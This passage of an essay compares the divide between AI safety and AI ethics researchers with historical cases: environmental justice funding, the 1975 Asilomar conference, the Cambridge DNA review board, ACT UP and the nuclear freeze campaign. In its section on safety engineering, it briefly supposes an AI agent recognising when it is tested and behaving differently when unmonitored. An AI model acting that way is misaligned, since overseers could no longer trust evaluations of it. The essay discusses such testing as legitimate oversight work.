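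In Platform for Just Climate's *Our Story*, the coalition takes credit for getting dozens of its recommendations into a 2020 congressional climate plan and about $55 billion for its priorities into the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to direct at least 40% of the benefits of climate and infrastructure spending to disadvantaged communities, and Moore became a chair of the White House's new advisory council on environmental justice. A Democratic administration might have done much of this without the platform. Congress cut funding for several of these programs in 2025, but the coalition was still active in 2026.

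### How foundations divided their money

The large groups and the community groups cooperated even though their funding was far from equal. *Grassroots Environmental Justice Work and Philanthropy* (Ramirez, Baptista and colleagues) cites an earlier study that put grassroots justice groups' share of environmental grants at 3.7% in 2000 and below 1% in the decades before that. *Growing Resources for Climate Justice Grassroots* (Garcia, 2023) reports that the richest 2% of environmental charities received half of all contributions and grants in 2009.

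Later estimates differ widely, mainly because researchers counted different things. Nonprofit Quarterly summarizes a Yale study of 220 foundations, and NCRP's *Overview of The Just Returns Project Series* covers 50 large climate funders. Axios' *BIPOC-led climate groups get bigger funding boost* (2024) gives figures for the Hewlett Foundation.

| Grants counted | Years | Recipients counted | Share |
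|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental grants (Garcia) | 2007–2009 | Any work classified as benefiting marginalized communities | 15% |
| 220 foundations, $4.9 billion (Nonprofit Quarterly) | 2015–2017 | Environmental justice category | 0.9% |
| 12 national foundations, $1.34 billion (Ramirez and colleagues) | 2016–2017 | Community-based justice groups and their alliances | just over 1% |
| 50 climate funders, sampled grants (NCRP) | 2016–2021 | Communities working on grassroots climate projects | under 3% |
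| Hewlett Foundation, climate grants (Axios) | 2021–2022 | Groups led by people of color | 9% |

The last column can't be read as a trend, because the 15% includes money for universities and large environmental groups whose work was classified as helping marginalized communities. Including this money makes a large difference, since Garcia also cites a finding that 91% of environmental justice funding went to organizations with a different primary mission. The Sierra Club alone received $213 million from the 220 foundations, about five times as much as the whole environmental justice category.

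Hewlett's 9% is up from 4% two years earlier. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund went from 21% to 35% over a similar period, according to Axios' *Philanthropies boost support for BIPOC-led groups* (2023). Both figures come from a campaign that asks foundations to pledge at least 30% of their climate money to justice-focused groups led by people of color. The campaign may have caused some of the increases, but it began in 2021, when many American institutions were paying more attention to race anyway.

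### Whether funders decide which risks get studied

Ramirez and colleagues interviewed staff at 14 foundations and 19 justice groups. The two sides named many of the same priorities, including climate change, energy and racial justice, but there were obstacles to funding, some of them administrative. Many funders follow a rule of thumb that a grant should not exceed a quarter of the recipient's annual budget. A foundation that follows this rule and whose smallest grant is $250,000 can't support a group that spends less than $1 million a year.

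Other obstacles were political. One funder said the foundation's leaders were put off by groups whose activities "might look like picket lines". An activist said, "we're trying to end capitalism, but capitalism is what keeps our doors open." Scholars call it "channeling" when funders favor professional organizations, and "co-optation" when they use restricted grants to steer activists toward milder tactics.

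None of the 14 foundations formally defined an environmental justice group, and staff estimates of these groups' share of environmental grants ranged from 5% to 80%. Some staff may have been thinking of more recent years or a broader set of recipients. Still, a funder that doesn't define a category can easily overestimate how much it gives to that category. The study has its own biases, since an alliance of justice groups helped pay for it and more than half of the foundations approached declined an interview.

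The danger became known despite the lack of foundation money. In 1987 the United Church of Christ documented that toxic waste sites were mostly in communities of color, at a time when grassroots justice groups received less than 1% of environmental grants. Funders had more influence over which groups could hire staff, travel to meetings and keep working for years.

The same is probably true of AI. Donors who worry about extreme risks prefer technical problems to social ones, and their money has helped AI safety grow, but researchers studied biased algorithms without those donors. Money may affect researchers' methods more than their topics. When Bo and colleagues surveyed safety and ethics researchers about studies with human subjects, the researchers named time, funding and access to participants as the main barriers. Randomized trials of how AI affects people are rare because they cost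 so much, while automated benchmarks are cheap. A poorly funded team might therefore study the same danger as a rich one but produce less persuasive evidence.

### What AI safety and AI ethics receive

AI funding is harder to compare than environmental funding because the published figures cover different things. In February 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to award about $40 million within months. That figure covers a single call for proposals, which is only part of what the foundation spends on AI.

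In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, which appears to be more than safety researchers were getting. But Humanity AI covers democracy, education, culture, work and security, and much of the money may go to organizations that aren't AI ethics groups. Something similar happened in environmental funding, where most of the money labeled "environmental justice" went to groups founded for other purposes.

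Company funding is the least visible. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund of just over $10 million for outside safety research, with help from private donors. The companies almost certainly spend far more on their own safety teams, but they do not usually report those teams' salaries and computing separately. Some of that work also improves their products, so even with full accounts, people could disagree about what to count as safety spending. One of the fund's private donors, the Packard Foundation, later joined Humanity AI, so at least one foundation has supported both safety and ethics work.

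Governments are a third source of funding. In 2023, Britain set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute is a government body that tests models, and outside researchers could not apply for most of the money.

Adding these sums or taking their ratio would produce a meaningless number. Individual organizations are easier to compare, and some of the differences are large. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on a single advertising campaign in 2026. The Ford Foundation's two grants to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, came to $2.1 million over about five years. Ford is not DAIR's only funder, and the two organizations don't represent their fields, but if they ran a joint campaign, the Future of Life Institute would pay for it and DAIR might worry about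 becoming a junior partner.

A proper comparison of funding would cover one year and one kind of recipient, such as independent non-profits, and count grants for safety work, ethics work, and work on both as three categories. It would also have to report company and government money separately, because a researcher who can't criticize an employer is in a different position from one with a foundation grant.

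### Whether the poorer partner can trust the richer

Community groups had reasons besides unequal funding to distrust national groups. When the platform appeared in 2019, Beverly Wright of the Deep South Center for Environmental Justice recalled that national groups had "cut off support to Louisiana" after Black communities there won environmental justice victories. Her organization still co-authored the platform. Distrust and unequal funding made cooperation difficult and slow but did not prevent it.

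The best-supported remedy is to agree on terms before writing a joint text. The principles of 1991 and 1996 guided the platform's drafting, so the large groups were accepting standards that community activists had written long before. Platform for Just Climate's *Partner Sign-in* lists some working assumptions that members also agreed on, including that they could find "a few areas" for joint work. This is a modest basis for a coalition, and it doesn't require anyone to forget the past. The Future of Life Institute did almost the opposite in 2023, when it cited the Parrots paper in a letter that the paper's authors had no part in writing.

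Some evidence also supports paying poorer groups to participate. The Kresge Foundation funded the negotiations, and all six national members now help to fund the coalition, while a justice group manages it. About two thirds of the core members are justice groups, so the richer partners pay without having a majority. Ramirez and colleagues also recommend travel money, because small groups often can't afford to attend meetings where they could get to know funders. Nobody has compared coalitions that paid their poorer members with coalitions that didn't, so the evidence is limited to one promising case.

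Sharing control of grants is a plausible remedy, but it has less evidence behind it. The Kresge Foundation describes funds that involve community leaders in their decisions, and an alliance that lets its members help divide money. Such intermediaries can accept a large grant and split it among groups too small to receive one directly. They received 36% of the money that the 12 national foundations gave to justice groups. But both funders and activists had reservations about intermediaries, which can act as gatekeepers themselves. The grants database that Ramirez and colleagues used also does not track how much of the money reaches local groups.

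None of these arrangements determines who speaks for the poorer side. In 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council voted to ban the Sierra Club, NRDC and others from Hopi land because their campaign against a power plant had cost the tribe its coal revenue. But many leaders of the campaign against coal were Hopi or Navajo. A safety funder that put one AI ethics researcher on its grants committee could likewise find that other ethics researchers disagreed with everything that person approved.

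The large environmental groups also had a practical reason to change. Fischer warned that an overwhelmingly white Sierra Club would lose influence as the country became more diverse, and a staff member at the National Parks Conservation Association said its old constituency was shrinking. AI safety groups may feel less need for AI ethics researchers, although messages about everyday harms do better with the public than messages about extinction.

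Time is a harder problem. A safety researcher who expects a catastrophe within ten years can't wait 29 years for a platform. But most of those years passed before formal negotiations began, and the negotiations took about a year. AI groups could move faster by starting with a small project. For example, a safety foundation might pay an ethics group to help design the audit of a hiring agent, give that group a say over what the auditors test, and guarantee the money even if the group refuses to sign the final report.

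## Who is admitted as an expert

Before two groups can argue over what an auditor should test, someone has to decide who takes part and what they may discuss. In 1975 a few biologists made those decisions for genetic engineering, and their meeting reached agreement in less than four days. People who had been left out then reopened the debate in public. Around 1990, AIDS activists won seats on the committees that planned drug trials. They changed the trials but soon quarreled among themselves.

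### The moratorium and the guest list

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called Berg to object. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that Berg dismissed the worry, then talked to colleagues and dropped the experiment.

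Many early researchers in the field had trained in biochemistry and knew little about handling germs, the microbiologist Norton Zinder said in a 1975 interview quoted in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010). Microbiologists, who already had rules for protecting laboratory workers, warned them.

In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics they did not already resist. The other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria can exchange. The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California.

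Berg drew up the guest list after asking the other organizers for names. Of the 153 people who came, 133 were molecular biologists, 16 were journalists and 4 were lawyers. The organizers wanted companies represented, and researchers from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle attended. They also invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. Beckwith couldn't come and suggested a younger member instead, but the organizers refused because they wanted senior scientists.

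Jonathan King of MIT, another member, wasn't there either. According to the historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Peterson cites, Berg believed King had been invited, but King denied it. King thought attending would have been "a set-up, to have one left guy" among 150 people. The group sent a document instead, which the organizer Sydney Brenner said most people "just read and threw away".

Attending the conference also had scientific value. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Alex Capron remembers scientists lining up at a payphone to tell colleagues at home about advances they had just heard of.

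### Weapons and human genetics

David Baltimore, speaking for the organizers, opened the meeting by saying that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that subject. The organizers' official reason for excluding it was that a 1972 treaty already covered such weapons, but South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) treats this as a pretext and reports that they feared an alarmist overreaction.

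One of the meeting's own working groups disagreed and had asked for an international ban on altering microorganisms for any military purpose. The historian Susan Wright, whose work Cobb draws on, found from tapes of the final session that several participants tried to add that some experiments should never take place. Berg and Baltimore resisted, and Baltimore explained that participants were split over whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about free inquiry. Berg then proposed a milder sentence, that some experiments should not be done with "the type of containment available today", and nearly everyone accepted it.

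The Soviet Union had already started a secret program to make weapons with recombinant DNA. A frank discussion at Asilomar probably wouldn't have stopped it, but might have made other governments more suspicious. Matthew Meselson, the molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, was not at the meeting. Cobb found no sign in the archives that anyone had considered inviting him.

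The organizers also left out the genetic alteration of people. Berg later said that there was too little time and that such uses seemed speculative and remote. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, he had wanted to talk about health hazards but had little chance to, because young Europeans argued until midnight about human engineering and the control of behavior. Much of the public shared those students' concern. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that people often saw recombinant DNA research as the start of engineering human beings, although the researchers were working with microbes.

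Even with those subjects set aside, the participants argued fiercely. Berg recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to that risk. Scientists could then resume the safer work without agreeing about the most dangerous experiments. Brenner suggested using bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. The working group on viruses proposed borrowing the National Cancer Institute's rules for tumor viruses.

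Defenders of the narrow agenda think it made this agreement possible. One of the four lawyers brought many of the leading participants back to Asilomar 25 years later, along with historians, officials and ethicists. In *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), the lawyer reports their consensus that the 1975 meeting succeeded only because the organizers had limited it to safety. Many of them were judging their own work, but their explanation is plausible. The 1975 participants could barely agree on a sentence about forbidden experiments, and adding eugenics and patents to the agenda would likely have made agreement harder.

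*CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticizes what the Asilomar agreement left for later. The scientists did not consider the deliberate release of altered organisms, because they felt unable to assess the risk. When companies began selling genetically modified crops, farmers, consumers and governments fought for years over ecology, patents and food security. The essay treats that fight as the public reopening everything Asilomar had excluded. This probably overstates the meeting's influence, since people might have fought over the crops regardless of what 150 biologists discussed in 1975. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy lies more in its model of scientists regulating themselves than in any particular rule.

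### Cambridge appoints its own board

The people left out had a say before genetically modified crops arrived. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two public hearings on Harvard's plan for a special recombinant DNA laboratory. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* describes residents crowding into City Hall in June and high school students opening the hearing with "This Land Is Your Land". Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning its abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople (MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* has the recording). At the second hearing, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments and for a board to examine them.

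The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the board. His letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), explains why he rejected two obvious designs. He expected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens to spend its time fighting over the neutral members. He thought a board of scientists would be no better, because the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed opinions.

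Sullivan therefore appointed residents to the board, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor, the secretary of a hospital's board and two doctors. The board could hire scientific consultants, ask for laboratory plans, and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. Like jurors, its members were lay judges with access to experts.

They recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra precautions. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Meselson, who supported it, both told The Harvard Crimson they were impressed. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the council adopted the board's proposals in February 1977 and voted down Vellucci's complete ban. The city's rules protected workers more than the federal ones did. The National Library of Medicine notes that universities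 had to put laboratory technicians' representatives on their safety committees and train people who did the work. Nobody at Asilomar had represented technicians, who would have been among the first to get sick.

This took Cambridge about six months. Cambridge is only one example, and the board may have succeeded partly because it didn't ban the research, since a ban might have impressed the scientists less. Still, the board got an opponent of the research to respect a decision in favor of it, which the Asilomar conference had not done.

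Senator Edward Kennedy said the Asilomar scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." In 1977, he and other members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the research nationally, and scientists lobbied against the bills. According to Distillations, Berg complained to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". None of the bills became law, so the federal guidelines bound researchers with federal grants but not private companies.

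The narrow circle succeeded if the scientists' aim was to keep control of their work, but it was less successful at winning trust. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, is sympathetic to the scientists and calls their agreement commendable, but notes that half a decade of recriminations followed.

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. This time the organizers included biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms in the program, and invited ethicists, social scientists and policy specialists. The meeting ended without a common set of rules. Defenders of the narrow 1975 agenda might have predicted this outcome, but the 2025 participants also had less need to agree because they had no moratorium to end.

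### AIDS activists on the trial committees

Unlike the Cambridge residents, AIDS activists became experts themselves. The sociologist Steven Epstein tells their story in *Impure Science* (1996). Many belonged to ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York in 1987, when AIDS was killing thousands of Americans a year and AZT was the only approved drug against the virus. Members of its treatment committee, few of whom had scientific training, taught themselves virology, statistics and drug regulation with help from a chemist, Iris Long.

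They used this knowledge to criticize how researchers designed trials. Patients who feared they were getting the placebo in an early AZT trial reportedly had their pills tested, or pooled them with other patients' pills so that everyone got some of the drug. The activists argued that patients will break rules they find intolerable, and that the data will then be wrong. They likewise argued that desperate people would lie to get into trials that excluded anyone taking other medicines.

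This turned a moral complaint into a point about method, which researchers had to answer by their own standards. It also helped that the activists were siding with one camp in an existing argument among experts. Some experts preferred "clean" trials with very similar patients, while others thought trials should resemble ordinary medical practice.

In 1989 federal officials accepted a plan to give experimental drugs to patients who couldn't join a trial. Around 1990 the government's network for AIDS trials opened its meetings to activists and gave them seats on its committees. Researchers relaxed some entry rules and let more participants take other medicines. The activists had learned the science, but researchers also needed their cooperation, because no trial could succeed if people with AIDS refused to enroll.

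Seats on committees created a new division inside ACT UP. Some members now spent their days with government scientists and knew far more than those who came to the weekly meetings. These insiders were mostly white, well-educated men. Other members, many of them women and people of color, thought the insiders had grown too close to officials and cared too little about who could get medical care at all. In 1991 some proposed a six-month halt to meetings with the officials. Early in 1992 some of the treatment specialists left to form the invitation-only Treatment Action Group.

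The activists who had demanded faster approval also became more cautious. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group infuriated other activists by asking regulators to require a large trial before giving early approval to saquinavir, a new type of AIDS drug. Critics could say the group had absorbed the experts' outlook, and the group could answer that it had learned from seeing drugs approved on weak evidence disappoint patients. Epstein's account supports both readings. Admission as experts was not the only cause of the split. ACT UP's members were also exhausted and grieving, and had long disagreed about whether to campaign on poverty and racism as well as drugs.

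### Who gets a seat in AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research written for governments and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, lists civil society reviewers from both communities. They include the Mozilla Foundation, Algorithm Audit and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, as well as the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI. This is a wider circle than Asilomar's. But reviewers comment on a text that other people have planned and drafted, whereas the environmental justice delegates of 1991 wanted to take part from the first assessment of needs.

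Government institutes have drawn senior technical staff from AI safety. Britain's institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its research director. In 2024 the United States chose Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, to head AI safety at its new institute. Both knew how to test advanced models, which few people outside the companies did. Berg could have defended his guest list on similar grounds, since the scientists he invited also had technical knowledge that few others shared.

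An institute that wants to test an AI hiring agent could follow any of the three older examples. A few model testers could agree on a method within days, but might forget to ask whether rejected applicants can appeal. A citizens' board could hear evidence from safety and ethics researchers and decide which tests the city or agency requires. Or ethics researchers could join the testing team, learn its methods, and then change them, as the AIDS activists did.

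Joining would be harder for ethics researchers than it was for AIDS activists, because a company can test a model without their help. They would have more bargaining power if the law required their agreement or if the tests needed volunteers whom they could recruit. An ethics researcher who spends two years on a government panel with safety researchers may also come to take loss of control more seriously, and colleagues who oppose any alliance could see that as proof that they had been co-opted. Fixed terms and regular reports back to the group might reduce the kind of distance that grew inside ACT UP. A safety researcher who joined an ethics group's project could face similar suspicion.

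### Safety engineering and claims of extinction

AI safety researchers also have to defend their own claim to expertise. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) describes their clash with security specialists over how to control AI and who decides whether it is safe. Heidy Khlaaf, the engineer who blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions, goes further and thinks an established profession already knows how to judge claims about risk.

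*WIRED* consulted Khlaaf as one of ten experts in November 2026. According to the summary on AI Now Institute's *Press* page, she separated real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims of extinction and pointed to the standards and methods of risk assessment. Computer Says Kill's *The AI Safety Circus w/ Heidy Khlaaf* presents her argument that AI companies are reducing this field to benchmark scores that prove very little.

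Safety engineers usually begin with a particular system in a particular place. They list the ways it could hurt someone, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and compare the result with a limit that society has accepted. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) traces such limits to the first risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War. No comparable limits exist for AI. The paper objects that the rush to military AI leaves technologists to make life-or-death decisions that legislatures should be making. This objection is close to Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar, but it also goes beyond boundary-work because it specifies what evidence an outsider would have to produce.

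The same standard can be applied to AI companies. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as about the most that a hazardous industry may impose on a member of the public. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, which is roughly 1% a year, or about a hundred times that limit. Khlaaf could answer that Hubinger's number is an opinion, with no analysis of failures behind it. But a nuclear operator has to show that a plant is safe enough before opening it, even if critics can't prove that it will explode. Many AI safety researchers want AI developers to carry the same burden.

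*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that independent experts are as worried as company staff, though it wasn't written as a reply to Khlaaf. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is good evidence that the fear isn't confined to people with company shares to sell. It is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at estimating catastrophes. Similarly, the biochemists of 1971 understood DNA very well but still needed microbiologists to tell them about infection.

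How well the older methods work also depends on the system. Engineers can calculate how often a valve will stick because they have records of similar valves, and a valve doesn't behave differently when it is being inspected. An AI agent can be given new tasks every day and might recognize when it is being tested. Safety researchers can reasonably say that no existing profession has a finished method for such a system. That justifies extending safety engineering, but not replacing it with forecasts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both, listing system safety assessment, effects on society and loss of control as separate parts of risk assessment.

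A safety engineer could ask who may grant the hiring agent access to personnel records, what happens if the agent misuses them, and how quickly someone can shut it off. An alignment researcher could test whether the agent behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. Neither can decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable. In Cambridge, Sullivan gave the equivalent question to a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor, and let them call the scientists as witnesses.

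## Whether one shared demand holds a coalition together

Groups that dispute each other's expertise can still ask a government for the same thing. In the early 1980s, American pacifists, arms control specialists and bishops endorsed one proposal to freeze the nuclear arms race, and within about three years they won over most of the public and the House of Representatives. Most climate campaigners wanted a new treaty before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, but they still split into rival networks.

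### What research on coalitions finds

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews sociological research on coalitions in almost every kind of social movement and identifies five things that help a coalition form: existing ties between the groups, compatible beliefs, a suitable form of organization, enough money and time, and a political threat or opening.

Existing ties between groups matter a great deal in building a coalition. Win Without War, an American coalition against the war in Iraq, consisted largely of groups that had worked together before or had links to one of five well-connected activists. When day-care workers went on strike in Berlin, feminist organizations never joined them, partly because nobody active in both movements could explain why the strike should concern feminists.

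Groups short of money have a reason to pool what they have, but a coalition takes money and staff time to run, so coalitions are more common when money is plentiful. Groups join more readily if they already work on several issues and can spare someone to attend meetings.

The evidence on beliefs is the most relevant to AI. An earlier meta-analysis found that compatible beliefs were critical and sometimes enough to produce a coalition. But a study of the American campaign against impure food in the late nineteenth century found that groups worked together without settling on one explanation, and that the variety of reasons helped broaden the coalition. Western farmers blamed big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought bad food gave people a taste for alcohol, and a consumers' league thought women had a duty to protect their households. Sunstein would call this an incompletely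 theorized agreement.

Van Dyke and Amos reconcile these findings by looking at how closely the groups work together. Groups that cooperate on a single event or law can hold quite different beliefs, while groups that meet constantly and plan everything jointly need more in common. Another review, Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), likewise finds that single-issue alliances are better at mobilizing people quickly than at coordinating them for years.

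A threat can bring groups together, but they may separate when it passes. One antiwar coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many members had seen Republican leaders as the problem. A new issue can also divide old partners. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, once campaigned with the National Organization for Women against domestic violence. After the Supreme Court legalized abortion in 1973, the issue became so central to feminism that Feminists for Life had trouble finding partners.

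This research explains how coalitions form better than it explains whether they succeed. Van Dyke and Amos say there is limited research on success, and very few studies of how coalitions operate cover right-wing ones. A comparison of five Latin American countries found that campaigns against free-market reforms did better where activists had built broad coalitions. Breadth may have helped them win, but the campaigns may also have attracted more partners because their causes were already popular.

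AI safety and AI ethics researchers have few ties to each other and hold different beliefs, so they could most plausibly form a loose alliance around one law. Binding standards for AI companies might be a suitable demand. The research gives little reason to expect such an alliance to last after the vote on that law.

### A call to halt the arms race

The defense researcher Randall Forsberg had been speaking to American peace groups since 1975. The historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she thought they needed more unity and a goal they could reach. In mid-1979 she suggested two goals, a nuclear freeze and a "nonintervention regime". By December, when she addressed the antinuclear organization Mobilization for Survival, she had dropped the second.

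Several peace groups were already asking the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them that if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". She later told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

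Her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which appeared in April 1980, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Pacifists could support this as a first step toward abolishing the weapons. Arms control specialists could support it because it would keep the two countries roughly equal and each could check the other's compliance. Churches and town meetings could oppose the arms race without having to judge the merits of particular missiles.

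In a 1993 study of the disarmament movement, the sociologist Robert Benford distinguished three types of dispute among activists. They disagreed about the diagnosis (what the problem was and who had caused it), about the remedy, and about how to present their cause to appeal to others. Forsberg's proposal avoided some disputes of each type, mostly by leaving things out.

The *Call* limited its diagnosis to weapons, although some activists also opposed nuclear power and Forsberg herself had wanted to oppose military intervention. For the remedy, it replaced a halt by one country with a halt by both. The organizers deliberately made the campaign look respectable. Its first coordinator, Randy Kehler, had gone to prison as a war resister, but he was also clean-cut and good at building consensus. The organizers turned down offers from East Coast peace groups to host the campaign, and put its headquarters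 in St. Louis, in the middle of the country.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers have disputes of all three types. A joint call for binding standards would settle part of the dispute over the remedy. The two groups would still have to avoid the other disputes, or at least keep them out of the text.

### From town meetings to Congress

Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups, then the general public, and finally enter electoral politics. But supporters in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot as early as November 1980, and won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Maar adds in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that Ronald Reagan, who won the presidency that day, carried 33 of the towns, and that 30 of those also backed the freeze. This is good evidence that the proposal appealed to people who disagreed about much else.

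In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people marched to Central Park in New York, according to Wittner, or about 750,000 according to *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign. Both describe the march as the largest political rally the country had seen. Its slogan was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", so the organizers had already added a second demand.

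That fall, ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties held votes on the freeze. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the other places. About a third of the American electorate could vote on it. Polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favor and 20% against. The supporters included the Roman Catholic Church, most other large religious bodies, 25 national labor unions and the American Nurses Association. Many of the organizations that endorsed the freeze had never before taken a position on defense.

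### What politicians did with the freeze

In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced that they would introduce a freeze resolution in Congress. The Reagan administration, which was expanding the country's nuclear forces, set up a group of officials from several departments to oppose it. Reagan said "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

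White House staff also considered borrowing the campaign's words. Maar quotes a memo by James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, who warned that without "freeze language" the administration would not succeed in "co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement". In April 1982 Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you."

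The House passed a freeze resolution in the spring of 1983. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* describes it as watered-down and says the Senate passed one too, but according to Wittner the administration defeated the resolution in the Republican-majority Senate. Also in 1983, Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to build defenses against nuclear missiles. It offered people who feared nuclear war a remedy that, unlike the freeze, didn't require either country to stop building weapons.

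The Democrats included the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won a second term. The two governments never negotiated a freeze. News coverage fell quickly after 1983. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older disarmament group to form what is now Peace Action. Wittner mentions no break between the pacifists and the churches, so the coalition seems to have shrunk rather than split.

Maar blames the decline partly on missile defense and partly on politicians who used the freeze to win elections and then weakened it. This happened even though the demand was fairly specific, and anyone could see whether a country was still testing and building nuclear weapons. A resolution let members of Congress support the idea without stopping any missiles. Asking both countries to stop had made the freeze popular, but it also meant that nothing could happen unless Reagan agreed to negotiate.

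Campaigners did better where Congress could act alone. In December 1982, Congress withheld money to start producing the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the freeze movement and write that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons program. But Congress only delayed the missile.

Historians disagree about the campaign's larger effects. Wittner gives it and similar movements abroad much of the credit for the arms cuts of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Others think Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. The campaign probably affected what he said in public, because his language changed just after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution. Its influence on the treaties is harder to judge, since they also required a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, though he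 said he had absorbed some of the peace movement's ideas.

The demand for "binding standards" would be easier to meet in name only than the demand for a freeze was. A law could require every AI company to publish a safety plan but let the company decide what goes in it, and legislators could truthfully call that a binding standard. Politicians can already use similar language about the White House's standards, which are voluntary.

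A demand closer to Forsberg's would be that no company may sell an AI hiring agent before an independent audit. Both communities could check whether a bill met that demand, and a national legislature could pass it without another country's agreement. More people might support standards that took effect only once China adopted them too, but a president who disliked the idea could block it by not negotiating.

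### Two climate networks

Environmental groups had lobbied on climate change since the 1980s through the Climate Action Network (CAN). Its members relied on scientific warnings and detailed knowledge of the negotiations. In *Networks in Contention*, the political scientist Jennifer Hadden (2015) found that the network of climate groups was small and cohesive for most of its history. It grew quickly before the Copenhagen summit and then fragmented.

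The rival network, Climate Justice Now! (CJN), began at the UN climate talks in Bali in December 2007. Its founders included Friends of the Earth International and the peasant movement La Vía Campesina, according to World Rainforest Movement's *Coalition created to intensify actions to prevent and respond to climate change*. Its *Founding Statement* (2007) condemned "false solutions" such as carbon offsets, which let a polluter pay for emission cuts elsewhere. CJN's members were concerned with what climate change would do to poor countries, indigenous peoples and women.

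The two networks had few members in common. In *The fracturing of the climate network*, a review of Hadden's book, Busby (2015) explains that they moved further apart as they came to disagree about tactics as well as framing. CAN mostly lobbied, while CJN attracted people from the global justice movement, which had tried to shut down the 1999 World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle.

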